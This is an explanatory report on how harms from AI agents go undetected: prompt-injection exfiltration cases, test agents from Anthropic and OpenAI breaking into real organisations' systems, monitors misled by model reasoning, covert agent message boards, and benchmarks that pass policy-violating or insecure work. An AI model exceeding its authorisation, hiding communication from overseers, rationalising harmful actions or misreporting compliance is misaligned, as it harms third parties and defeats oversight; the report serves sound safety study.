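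The 88% rate isn't a good estimate for commercial products. The model tested, Qwen2.5 7B, is very small by current standards, and the harness gave it few instructions besides how to use its tools. Lan and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they used simple attack text, but a product with stronger protections could have a much lower rate. The finding about normal answers is more likely to apply to commercial products, since an agent using any model can make a request without mentioning it in the answer.

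### How often do newer models obey?

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates. The researchers ran 5,200 tests on 13 models, giving them web pages in four formats. The models followed planted instructions in up to 8% of cases. Smaller models that received the page as plain text had the highest rates, and formats that preserved the page's structure reduced compliance.

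These results support the defenders' case that models often ignore planted text. They also count against Lan and colleagues' suggestion that more capable models might be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. But Khodayari and colleagues assessed the practical risk from text already on the web, much of which has nothing to do with theft, while Lan and colleagues designed their pages to steal a secret.

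An attacker can also keep trying. Radware's first attempts failed because ChatGPT recognised the request as malicious or refused to send personal data, but the researchers revised the email until it worked in every repeated test. If an attacker sent an agent 20 emails and each had an independent 8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 81% of the time. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, and 8% was the highest rate in the study, so the calculation shows only that a low success rate per attempt can still leave a considerable risk.

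For this reason, Willison is sceptical of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks. Gavish (2026), writing from the defenders' side in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection and move on.

Providers can still block a particular route for taking data out once somebody reports it, and Willison acknowledges that they promptly fixed almost all the flaws he lists. A fix on the provider's servers protects every customer at once, as it did with EchoLeak. Such a fix doesn't help a company that connects an agent to its own mix of email, files and web tools, because no single provider controls the combination.

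### What attackers have tried

Researchers have found many planted instructions on the public web, but few aimed at stealing data. Khodayari and colleagues examined 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one affected page per 100,000 addresses. The purposes of these injections included promoting a reputation, disrupting AI systems and protecting a site's content from them. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display.

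In April 2026, Google reported on its search for prompt injections in a public web archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions to AI systems about how to treat the site. A small number tried to steal data, but they were crude, and Google's example seemed to be a website owner's experiment. Injections Google classed as malicious, which include attempts to steal data and commands to delete files, rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the number of cases, so a few new pages might account for the rise.

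Other reports describe attempts with a clearer criminal purpose. In March 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a web page with planted text meant to get an advert past an AI reviewer. Zscaler, another security company, found sites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for such attacks.

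Planted text shows that someone attempted a theft, but a web scan can't show whether any agent obeyed the text or what data the agent sent. The scans could also miss the most dangerous attacks. EchoLeak and ShadowLeak both arrived by email, which no scan of public pages covers. Google also searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", but the EchoLeak email avoided mentioning AI.

### What "no known exploitation" can mean

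*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft reported no known exploitation of EchoLeak against customers, and that ShadowLeak wasn't evidence of a public campaign against victims. Ravia goes further on EchoLeak, writing that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. According to GCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" for exploitation on 14 June 2025, only three days after EchoLeak became public.

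A statement that nobody knows of a theft is good evidence only if somebody searched records that would have shown one. Microsoft was in the best position to run that search for EchoLeak, because the stolen data would have passed through its Teams service. If the company kept records of that traffic, it could have searched them for requests to unfamiliar sites with unusually long addresses. Ravia's account of Microsoft's assurance doesn't specify which records the company searched or how far back they went.

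Aim Security had a working attack in January 2025, but the public first heard of it on 11 June. By then, a customer that kept its network logs for 90 days would have had none from before 13 March to search.

At the time, Copilot also sometimes read files without recording this in its audit log. The chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio noticed the problem on 4 July 2025. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes how he could cause it by asking Copilot to summarize a file and not link to it. Another researcher had reported the problem a year earlier, so it probably existed throughout the months in which EchoLeak worked. Microsoft fixed it in August 2025 and told Pistachio that it did not plan to disclose it to customers.

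*Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) reports that the gap in the audit log concerned files in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document storage service. The gap may not have included emails such as the one that started EchoLeak. But EchoLeak could take data from SharePoint files, and customers couldn't rely on the log to show which of those files Copilot had read.

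Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak, but a theft could have gone unnoticed. It is plausible that no attacker used it, since it took skilled researchers to combine several flaws. Customers could do even less to check for ShadowLeak, because their own network records would look the same whether or not the agent had sent their data to an attacker.

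## How do agents' rule breaches stay buried in logs?

A company that runs its own agents has the records that a ShadowLeak victim would lack, but it may not read them. In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during security tests. The earliest went undetected for about six to eight months, although the company had the transcripts all along.

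Reading the records isn't always enough either. OpenAI's staff saw signs that its agents were getting around restrictions but let the tests continue. Weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

### How sealed tests reached real organisations

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a machine and find a piece of secret information called the flag. Irregular, a company that works with Anthropic on evaluations, built the tests. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look for the flag.

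| Model | What it did on real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Gained administrator access to a third party's machine, collected passwords and read one person's personal information | The model used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Mistook a real company for its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
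| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package and used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

None of these runs ended because a person stepped in, although each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. (The four incidents don't include one that the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August from its own testing of Mythos 5.)

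A reader of the transcripts could have seen that something was wrong, though not always straight away. The Opus 4.7 run that Anthropic studied most closely contains more than 2,000 actions. The model spent the first 1,807 on its intended target and found the real company shortly afterwards, so someone reading the first 85% would have seen only the planned exercise.

Earlier in the Opus 4.6 transcript, the model had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it couldn't finish the task. It recognised this and tried to abort, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. A person who saw the first attempt to abort could have ended the test before the model reached anyone else's machine.

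### Why nobody read the transcripts

Anthropic ran these tests in bulk. It monitored some high-risk tests, including in real time, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

A sample can easily miss rare events. Anthropic's first large review covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained break-ins. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance. Even if the sample included a break-in, the check would still have had to detect it. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its sample, so these figures only illustrate the problem.

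Staff also had little reason to suspect these tests in particular. Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A model in a properly sealed environment can't hurt anyone outside it, and the test is meant to produce transcripts full of hacking. The break-ins therefore looked much like normal results to anyone who believed the environment was sealed.

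OpenAI's announcement on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to start looking for incidents two days later, and it found three in only about a day. Meta also reported in the following weeks that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### What the first search missed

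The earliest of those three incidents, from April, had gone undetected for 85 to 114 days, but the search missed an older one from January. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, which overlooked a set of tests in which the model had internet access. The company found the transcripts of these tests, including the Opus 4.6 run, in August while collecting material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

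If Anthropic recognised the January incident in August as well, the delay was between 182 days (31 January to 1 August) and 242 days (1 January to 31 August). The delay could be slightly longer, because the company had to scan the transcripts after finding them and published the case in early September. At least 8 of those days, and perhaps 38 or more, came after the first search identified the other three incidents.

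The search itself had failed silently, giving a plausible result with no sign that anything was missing. The research services in the study by Dip and colleagues did the same when they returned too few records.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records from its security research team, its training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

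This is good evidence that those records contain few other break-ins of this kind. But the first stage could have missed an agent that misused a password or a file without going online. The result also doesn't rule out less serious breaches. In a separate review of recent internal tests, Anthropic found several misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to a break-in outside the test environment.

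### What outsiders noticed

PyPI removed the malicious package within about an hour, but nobody is known to have traced it to its source. Anthropic informed PyPI after finding the transcript in July.

Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the package belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in isolation to check whether they are malicious. These companies are unusually well placed to notice an attack, yet one vendor's scanner leaked credentials that the model used to get into the vendor's database.

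A registry can recognise malicious code without knowing who published it. Mythos 5 had registered with a disposable email address, which would have given an investigator little help in tracing the publisher. Removing the package stopped it from spreading but didn't reveal that an AI company's test was attacking real systems or that the model was still running.

While reading the user list of a company it had attacked, Opus 4.7 found accounts whose names referred to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had created them. An employee who saw such an account might reasonably have taken it for a colleague's test.

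Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the break-ins.

### From an operational failure to misaligned behaviour

Anthropic initially misjudged what the transcripts showed. On 30 July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It reasoned that the models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they had arguably reasonable grounds to believe the systems they found were simulated.

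By September, Anthropic had changed its view. It now attributes the behaviour to two forms of misalignment. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

The first explanation relied heavily on the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of the original model's tool calls, one at a time. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

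Researchers also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When they added stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the researchers added an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package.

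The model's answers also depended partly on who seemed likely to read them. When researchers asked whether its actions might cause real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. The share rose to 27% when they described the question as a private note. This is another reason not to rely on a model's explanation in a transcript as an account of why it acted.

Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. It acted against the company in about 69% of replays. When researchers added a notice to the company's system forbidding access, this fell to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information.

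In July, Anthropic found it encouraging that the internal research model stopped when it recognised a real company. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. The original outcome may have been lucky, and a company can't count on a model to end a breach that no person has noticed.

These experiments have weaknesses. Anthropic used AI models to classify many of the results, and a replay can't exactly reproduce the original conditions. The company also found no single cause for the biased reasoning. Still, the replays are more reliable than the models' own explanations because they show what happened when the evidence changed.

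The operational explanation was incomplete rather than wrong, since Anthropic still believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been sealed. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. METR can examine transcripts from outside the incident period and speak to employees, who may share confidential information. This is an important check because, until the agreement, Anthropic had been investigating its own models with records that outsiders mostly couldn't see.

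### How a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor

Automated monitors can make the same mistake as Anthropic's first analysis. Anthropic tested whether its existing tools would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its coding agent's auto mode checks each proposed action and can block it. Its offline monitor, an AI system, reviews transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for sabotage.

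| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | Would the offline monitor have flagged the incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably not: it flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Yes: it flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Yes, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |

The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated and the activity as therefore allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the instructions, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of actions.

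Removing the reasoning wouldn't always help. In the internal model's transcript, the reasoning revealed the harm, and the monitor didn't flag the actions or results themselves. Reviewing each transcript with and without the reasoning might catch both kinds of case, although Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

Anthropic also has classifiers that block hacking by its customers. They would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, because the instructions describe a hacking exercise. Anthropic leaves these classifiers out of security tests because they flag so much legitimate activity. A useful monitor for these tests has to distinguish an attack on the intended target from an attack on someone else.

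Since the incidents, Anthropic has built a monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, its new blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. That is encouraging, but the company built them after learning what had gone wrong, so the tests are weaker evidence that they would catch unfamiliar kinds of breach.

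An alert also helps only if the person who receives it acts on it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face break-in first?

Several people at OpenAI saw parts of the problem before the break-in at Hugging Face. The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. They began using it as a message board, leaving files there for one another. They also found a way to make Artifactory send internet requests for them.

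The following dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), while the June alert comes from Axios.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left the first note for other agents | No response reported |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | In late May, an internal team saw forbidden internet access and use of the message board |
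| 26 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4 July | Caused an outage through heavy use | The security team opened an incident on 5 July and later rebuilt Artifactory |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and built a new message board | No response reported |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face disclosed the activity on 16 July |
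| 19 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, according to SiliconANGLE, and disclosed it three days before the alert that led OpenAI to investigate. The agents first extracted credentials from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so detection took five days at most, while OpenAI took nine days to make the connection.

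OpenAI had noticed the agents' earlier rule breaches before its alert on 19 July, which came 54 days after an agent first reached the internet and 22 days after an alert in June. Axios reports that responders had traced the June alert to agents using the message board to move through the network. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were unaware of the message board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Both accounts can be true if the people who knew about the message board didn't tell those leaders, or if nobody explained why it mattered.

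The repair in July may have made the problem look smaller. Rebuilding Artifactory wiped the message board as a side effect, and OpenAI resumed its security evaluations, but the agents had a new one by 8 July. The repair had fixed the outage, which was the visible symptom, but the agents still tended to look for ways round their restrictions.

Anthropic might have found its incidents much sooner by reviewing more transcripts. OpenAI already had several of the important observations but still needed someone to connect them and stop the tests. OpenAI is reviewing the processes that shaped its response.

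Hugging Face also had more to notice than the organisations that Claude models entered. OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios, and investigators later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the logs. In each of Anthropic's incidents, one model worked alone, and in the three that Anthropic disclosed in July, the model used basic techniques such as trying weak passwords. Small intrusions like these are easier to overlook, even at a company with good security.

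### When victims hear from the AI company

The Australian government learned of a breach only after OpenAI had discovered it. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a portal run by Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). The portal contained private information, though OpenAI's agents didn't access individuals' medical records.

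*OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that officials heard about the breach almost three months after it happened. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then told reporters that an agent had "infiltrated" the website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026).

Those three months ended when OpenAI told the government about the breach, so they include however long the company had already known. OpenAI has apologised for not acting more promptly. The distinction between detection and notification mattered little to the government, because it couldn't investigate or warn anyone until it knew.

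India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said on 15 October that AI companies had told it their agents exceeded their authorisation during tests and read confidential records in Indian organisations' live systems. None of the organisations had detected the access themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Autonomous AI Agents Access Live Systems of Indian Orgs* (2026) adds that the AI companies found every case through internal reviews.

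Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that most of the targeted companies did not know anyone had breached their networks. The reports may differ because they count different cases. CERT-In also described attacks by criminals using freely available AI tools, which it found through its own investigations.

Even the stronger version doesn't show that organisations always miss intrusions by agents. CERT-In learned of these cases from AI companies, and an organisation that spotted an intruder without realising it was an AI agent would probably have treated the case as an ordinary attack. The Hugging Face case shows that a victim can detect agents before their developer does.

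The cases show how much victims can depend on the developer. CERT-In describes the disclosures as voluntary, and an organisation that misses an intrusion will hear of it only if the AI company searches its own records, recognises the victim's systems and decides to report what it found. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the victims, so some of its cases may overlap with incidents already described here.

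## Do tests of agents register harms that leave the task looking successful?

Developers could catch some silent harms before release by testing for them. But many tests measure only whether the task ended with the right result, so an agent can skip a required check or write insecure code and still get a full score. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined customer-service runs that had passed a standard test. About 27% of GPT-5's successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information, as did up to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's.

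Other kinds of tests examine what the agent did during the task. They catch more of these problems, though each kind misses different ones.

### Comparing the final state with a target

Many tests score an agent by comparing the state of its environment after the run with a target set by the test's designers. τ²-bench, the source of the customer-service conversations that Advani examined, works mainly this way. The agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecom company, and a program then checks whether the company's database contains what it should.

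This method exposes the false claims of success that Advani counted. It also catches many forbidden actions. For example, if the airline's policy forbids a cancellation and the agent cancels anyway, the database won't match the target.

A company serving real customers has no target final state for each conversation, so it may ask an AI judge to read the transcript instead. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) compared this method with a final-state check on 2,160 simulated conversations. When the judge assessed a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the final-state check on only 56.2% of conversations.

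Two people also reviewed 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a change the policy forbade. The judge passed at least ten of the 11, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge passed six. With the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly. Final-state scoring is therefore a fairly strong way to catch forbidden changes where a target exists.

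Checking the final state misses harms that don't change it. Suppose a shop has recalled a kettle and owes every buyer $40, payable to the card they used. The shop requires its agent to check a caller's identity first. A stranger who has found a customer's order number asks for the refund. The agent skips the identity check, reads out the customer's name and address to confirm the order, and sends $40 to the customer's card.

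The run passes because the database shows one refund of the right amount to the right card. But the database has no record that a stranger now has the customer's address.

τ²-bench has this gap. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that none of the scoring rules for its shop tasks check whether the agent confirmed the customer's identity before acting. In 17 of 1,368 runs, agents looked up products before they had done so, and 13 of those runs got full marks. These agents read only the product catalogue, so they exposed no personal data. But reading a customer's record wouldn't have changed the database either.

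An agent can also reach the right result by luck. One airline policy in the test lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. If a customer says they booked this morning, an agent might cancel without checking the booking date. The final state is correct if the customer told the truth.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers turned the airline's written policy into short programs that look up the facts each rule depends on. Whenever an agent changed the database, the researchers checked whether the agent had already obtained those facts. Across six models, between 8% and 17% of the runs that changed data ended in the correct state even though the agent had skipped a required check. The method appears reliable, since it found every such case, with no false alarms, in about 400 runs that one researcher had labelled by hand.

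Some shortcuts are more deliberate. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, a workaround the policy didn't permit. It then cancelled the reservation without checking whether the customer had already flown part of the trip. The test gave the run full credit because cancellation was the expected outcome.

### How large is the gap between completion and compliance?

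Some benchmarks report a second score that counts a task only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) gives the formula for one such score, completion under policy:

CuP = (1/*N*) Σ (*C*ᵢ × *P*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *C*ᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task *i* and 0 if it didn't, and *P*ᵢ is 1 if it followed the policy and 0 if it didn't. If an agent completes 24 of 100 tasks but violates the policy in nine of those 24, its completion rate is 24% and its CuP is 15%.

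Those figures are close to real results from ST-WebAgentBench, a test of agents that do office work in a web browser. Agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% without breaking a rule, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). The agents therefore broke at least one rule in more than a third of their apparent successes.

Cao and colleagues applied a similar standard to three models on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. GPT-5 judged each transcript on whether the agent had followed the policy, described it correctly, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, respected the customer's wishes and answered the customer's questions.

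| Model and type of task | Success rate | Success with no violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, shop | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, shop | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, shop | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

The second score can change which model looks better. Mistral-Large-3 completed more shop tasks than Kimi-K2-Thinking, but far fewer of them without a violation.

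The researchers read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and agreed with it on about 94% to 95% of them. Most of the flagged violations were therefore genuine, but this check doesn't measure how many the judge missed. The violations also vary a lot in importance. In the airline tasks, only 24% to 35% of errors, depending on the model, were actions that broke policy. Many of the others were false statements about the rules or the data, which can mislead a customer without changing any record.

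Other studies of these benchmarks report widely different violation rates. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) found violations in only one of 152 successful airline runs in one set and ten of 189 in another. It attributes the low counts to forbidden changes often making the final state wrong, which causes the run to fail. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one breach of procedure in 48 of 58 runs with perfect scores, all from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model.

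These results, from about 1% to 83%, probably depend more on which rules the researchers counted than on how often agents do harm. *Willful Disobedience* counted steps such as asking for confirmation and verifying an action afterwards, which agents can often skip without consequence. The 8% to 17% range from Rabinovich and colleagues is the most useful for silent harm, because in each case the agent changed a record without the facts it needed. The changes turned out to be correct, so this range measures risk rather than actual harm.

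### What other checks can reveal

One alternative is to compare the state of everything the agent could have changed, before and after the run. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks governed by company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. In one task, the agent had to add three exit interviews to a calendar that already held 283 events. To pass, it had to leave exactly 286 events in the calendar and only the original seven messages in the mailbox. An agent that booked the right interviews but also sent an unrequested email would fail.

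The best model in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2% of runs. The best score a month earlier was 21.9%, so current models may do considerably better. A run fails if the agent leaves work unfinished or takes a forbidden action, so the score doesn't measure silent harm directly.

Nearly all of the failed runs ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook, which shows how an agent's report can hide a breach. In one task, the handbook prohibited sending an insurer a request based on a laboratory result more than six months old. The result was one day too old, and its date was in the file name. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent the request without opening the file and reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

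Counting calendar events would miss an existing meeting that the agent moved to the wrong day, just as counting rows would miss the wholesaler's shifted discounts. Comparing the contents, as DELEGATE-52 does with documents, would catch both errors. But a before-and-after comparison can't reveal that an agent read a file it should have left alone, because reading doesn't change the file.

Checking the sequence of actions can reveal unauthorised reading, and it would catch the skipped identity check in the kettle example. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) combines this with checks on the final state in 555 customer-management tasks. It also penalises an agent for attempting a forbidden action that the software blocks, which a check of the final state alone would miss.

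Sequence checks can miss harms too. In one of the runs, an agent processed the same $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, its actions and their order all passed. The duplicate showed only in the final state, where the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155.

An agent that does nothing breaks few rules, so a test also needs to check that the agent did the work. On tasks with explicit prohibitions, agents avoided everything prohibited in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that final-state scoring rewards inaction when the right response is to refuse a request. Such scoring also misses an agent that promises a customer something forbidden but never acts on the promise.

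Testers can plant a record that the agent has no legitimate reason to touch, like the canaries that owners plant in live systems. If the record changes, or its contents appear in the transcript, the agent has done something it shouldn't have. The check is easy to run and doesn't require anyone to judge the agent's intentions.

A planted record can expose a violation only if the agent reaches it. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested whether agents stayed within set limits while trying to obtain a hidden value. The rule-based check on the outcome missed 331 of the 558 runs with a violation, which an AI judge found by reading the transcripts. Searching the transcripts for the hidden value would have caught only 46 of the 331, because in the other 285 the agent crossed a boundary without the value appearing in the transcript. A tester could plant more records but would have to guess where agents were likely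 to stray.

The *ScopeBench* judge seems much more useful than the one Im tested, possibly because it checked for specific boundary crossings, while Im's judge had to decide whether a whole conversation was correct. The *ScopeBench* violation count also depends on the judge, so any mistakes it made would change the count.

Some harms begin only after a test has ended. For example, an agent may save a planted instruction and leak data when it follows that instruction in a later session. Scoring the agent only at the end of the first session would miss the leak. The tester could catch it by keeping the environment running, giving the agent several more ordinary tasks and then scoring it again.

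Scoring after a delay could also reveal damage that spreads, such as a wrong discount that reaches later invoices. It takes more effort, because the tester has to simulate the later work and decide how long to wait. It also makes the cause harder to identify, since the agent may make new mistakes in the meantime. Banerjee et al. and Panavas et al. both score each run when it ends, so their results don't cover this kind of harm.

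### Code that passes its tests but is insecure

Programmers usually test code by running it on sample inputs and checking the results. This has the same weakness as final-state scoring, because insecure code can give the right answer to every ordinary input. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in code from seven frameworks for building or running agents. Four divide the work between several agents with different roles, and three use a single agent.

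The researchers gave each framework the same 150 security-related Python programming tasks. Some were to write a secure version of insecure code, and others were to repair a known flaw in a real project. Twenty of the 1,050 runs produced no valid output, which left 1,030 transcripts ("execution traces" in the study).

They ran four checks on the code. First, they checked whether it was valid Python, and second, whether it passed the available functional tests. Third, they used a program to search it for known security problems. Fourth, they estimated how easily an attacker could exploit it, for instance by looking for places where a user's input could reach a dangerous command. Code that passed the first two checks but failed either of the others was a possible silent failure. They found 252 of these, and manual review confirmed 170.

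| Category | What the agent did | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Left out a necessary protection or kept a dangerous command | 82 (48%) |
| Introduction | Added a vulnerability that wasn't in the original code | 52 (31%) |
| Inadequacy | Added a protection that an attacker could get around | 36 (21%) |

In one case of omission, an agent was asked to repair code that built a system command from a user's input. It limited the input's length and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the code passed.

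Inadequate protections had the highest average score for ease of exploitation. They may also be harder for a reviewer to spot, since some protection is visible.

An omission can pass from one agent to the next. In one task, a planning agent divided the work into reading a file and formatting the response, but didn't mention that users should be able to open files only in a particular folder. The engineering agent followed the plan and wrote code that let users open files outside that folder. The reviewing agent checked the code against the plan and approved it.

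Of the 115 silent failures from multi-agent frameworks, 31 began with an omission in the plan and 29 with an omission in the design. In another 27, all from ChatDev and MetaGPT, the design introduced a new vulnerability. These two frameworks also generate extra material such as configuration files. In all three patterns, a reviewing agent was present but failed to stop the problem.

These figures can't show how often reviewing agents fail. If a reviewer found a vulnerability and another agent fixed it, the final code would pass the security checks and never enter the set of 170. Still, having several agents didn't make the code safer overall. Confirmed silent failures occurred in about 19% of the multi-agent frameworks' 600 attempts and 12% of the single-agent frameworks' 450. New vulnerabilities accounted for most of the difference.

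The frameworks also tended to make the same mistakes. On 26 tasks, at least three frameworks produced the same type of vulnerability, and these cases made up 107 of the 170. The shared model, GPT-4o-mini, may be the reason, though similar prompts and difficult tasks could also explain the overlap. A reviewing agent that runs on the same model as the programming agent may overlook the same flaws.

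The 170 cases are much better evidence of how insecure code passes tests than of how often it does so today, because GPT-4o-mini is far behind current models and the researchers chose some tasks specifically to find more examples of particular failures. The researchers rated 22 of the vulnerabilities critical, 53 high, 94 medium and one low.

### How should a severity grade treat a hidden harm?

Manufacturing engineers have long considered how hard a failure is to detect when they rank risks. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways a product or process could fail and rate each one from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often they expect it) and detection. A detection rating of 1 means that existing checks will almost certainly catch the failure, and 10 means that they almost certainly won't. Traditionally, engineers multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority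 number between 1 and 1,000.

Here are illustrative ratings for two failures by a software agent:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes a production database | 8 | 3 | 1 | 24 |
| Shifts the discounts in a price list | 6 | 3 | 9 | 162 |

The shifted discounts score almost seven times as high as the deletion because nobody is likely to notice them, even though the deletion is more severe and equally likely. If the company added a check that lowered the detection rating for the discounts from 9 to 2, their score would fall to 36.

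The usual objection is that the product has no sound meaning because the ratings are only ranks. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose the deletion would do ten times as much harm as the shifted discounts if someone noticed both immediately, and that hiding a harm makes it five times as harmful. The deletion would then be twice as serious as the hidden discounts, although its risk priority number is much lower. Very different risks can also get the same number. A failure rated 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection scores 60, and so does one rated 2, 10 and 3.

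In 2019, the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product of the severity, occurrence and detection ratings with a table. Engineers look up the three ratings in the table and get an "action priority" of high, medium or low. The table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection.

Under this table, both of the agent's failures have low priority. If the shifted discounts had a severity of 8, they would move up to medium, while the deletion would stay low. Difficulty of detection still matters, but it can't by itself make a moderate, infrequent harm look urgent. Someone worried about silent harms might reasonably find this too lenient, because a hidden failure may be rated as infrequent only because few people have looked for it.

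The standard detection rating also concerns whether checks will catch a fault before the product reaches a customer. With agents, the damage may already have begun, so how soon someone will notice it matters more. The handbook's supplementary method for this rates how well a system monitors itself while the customer is using it.

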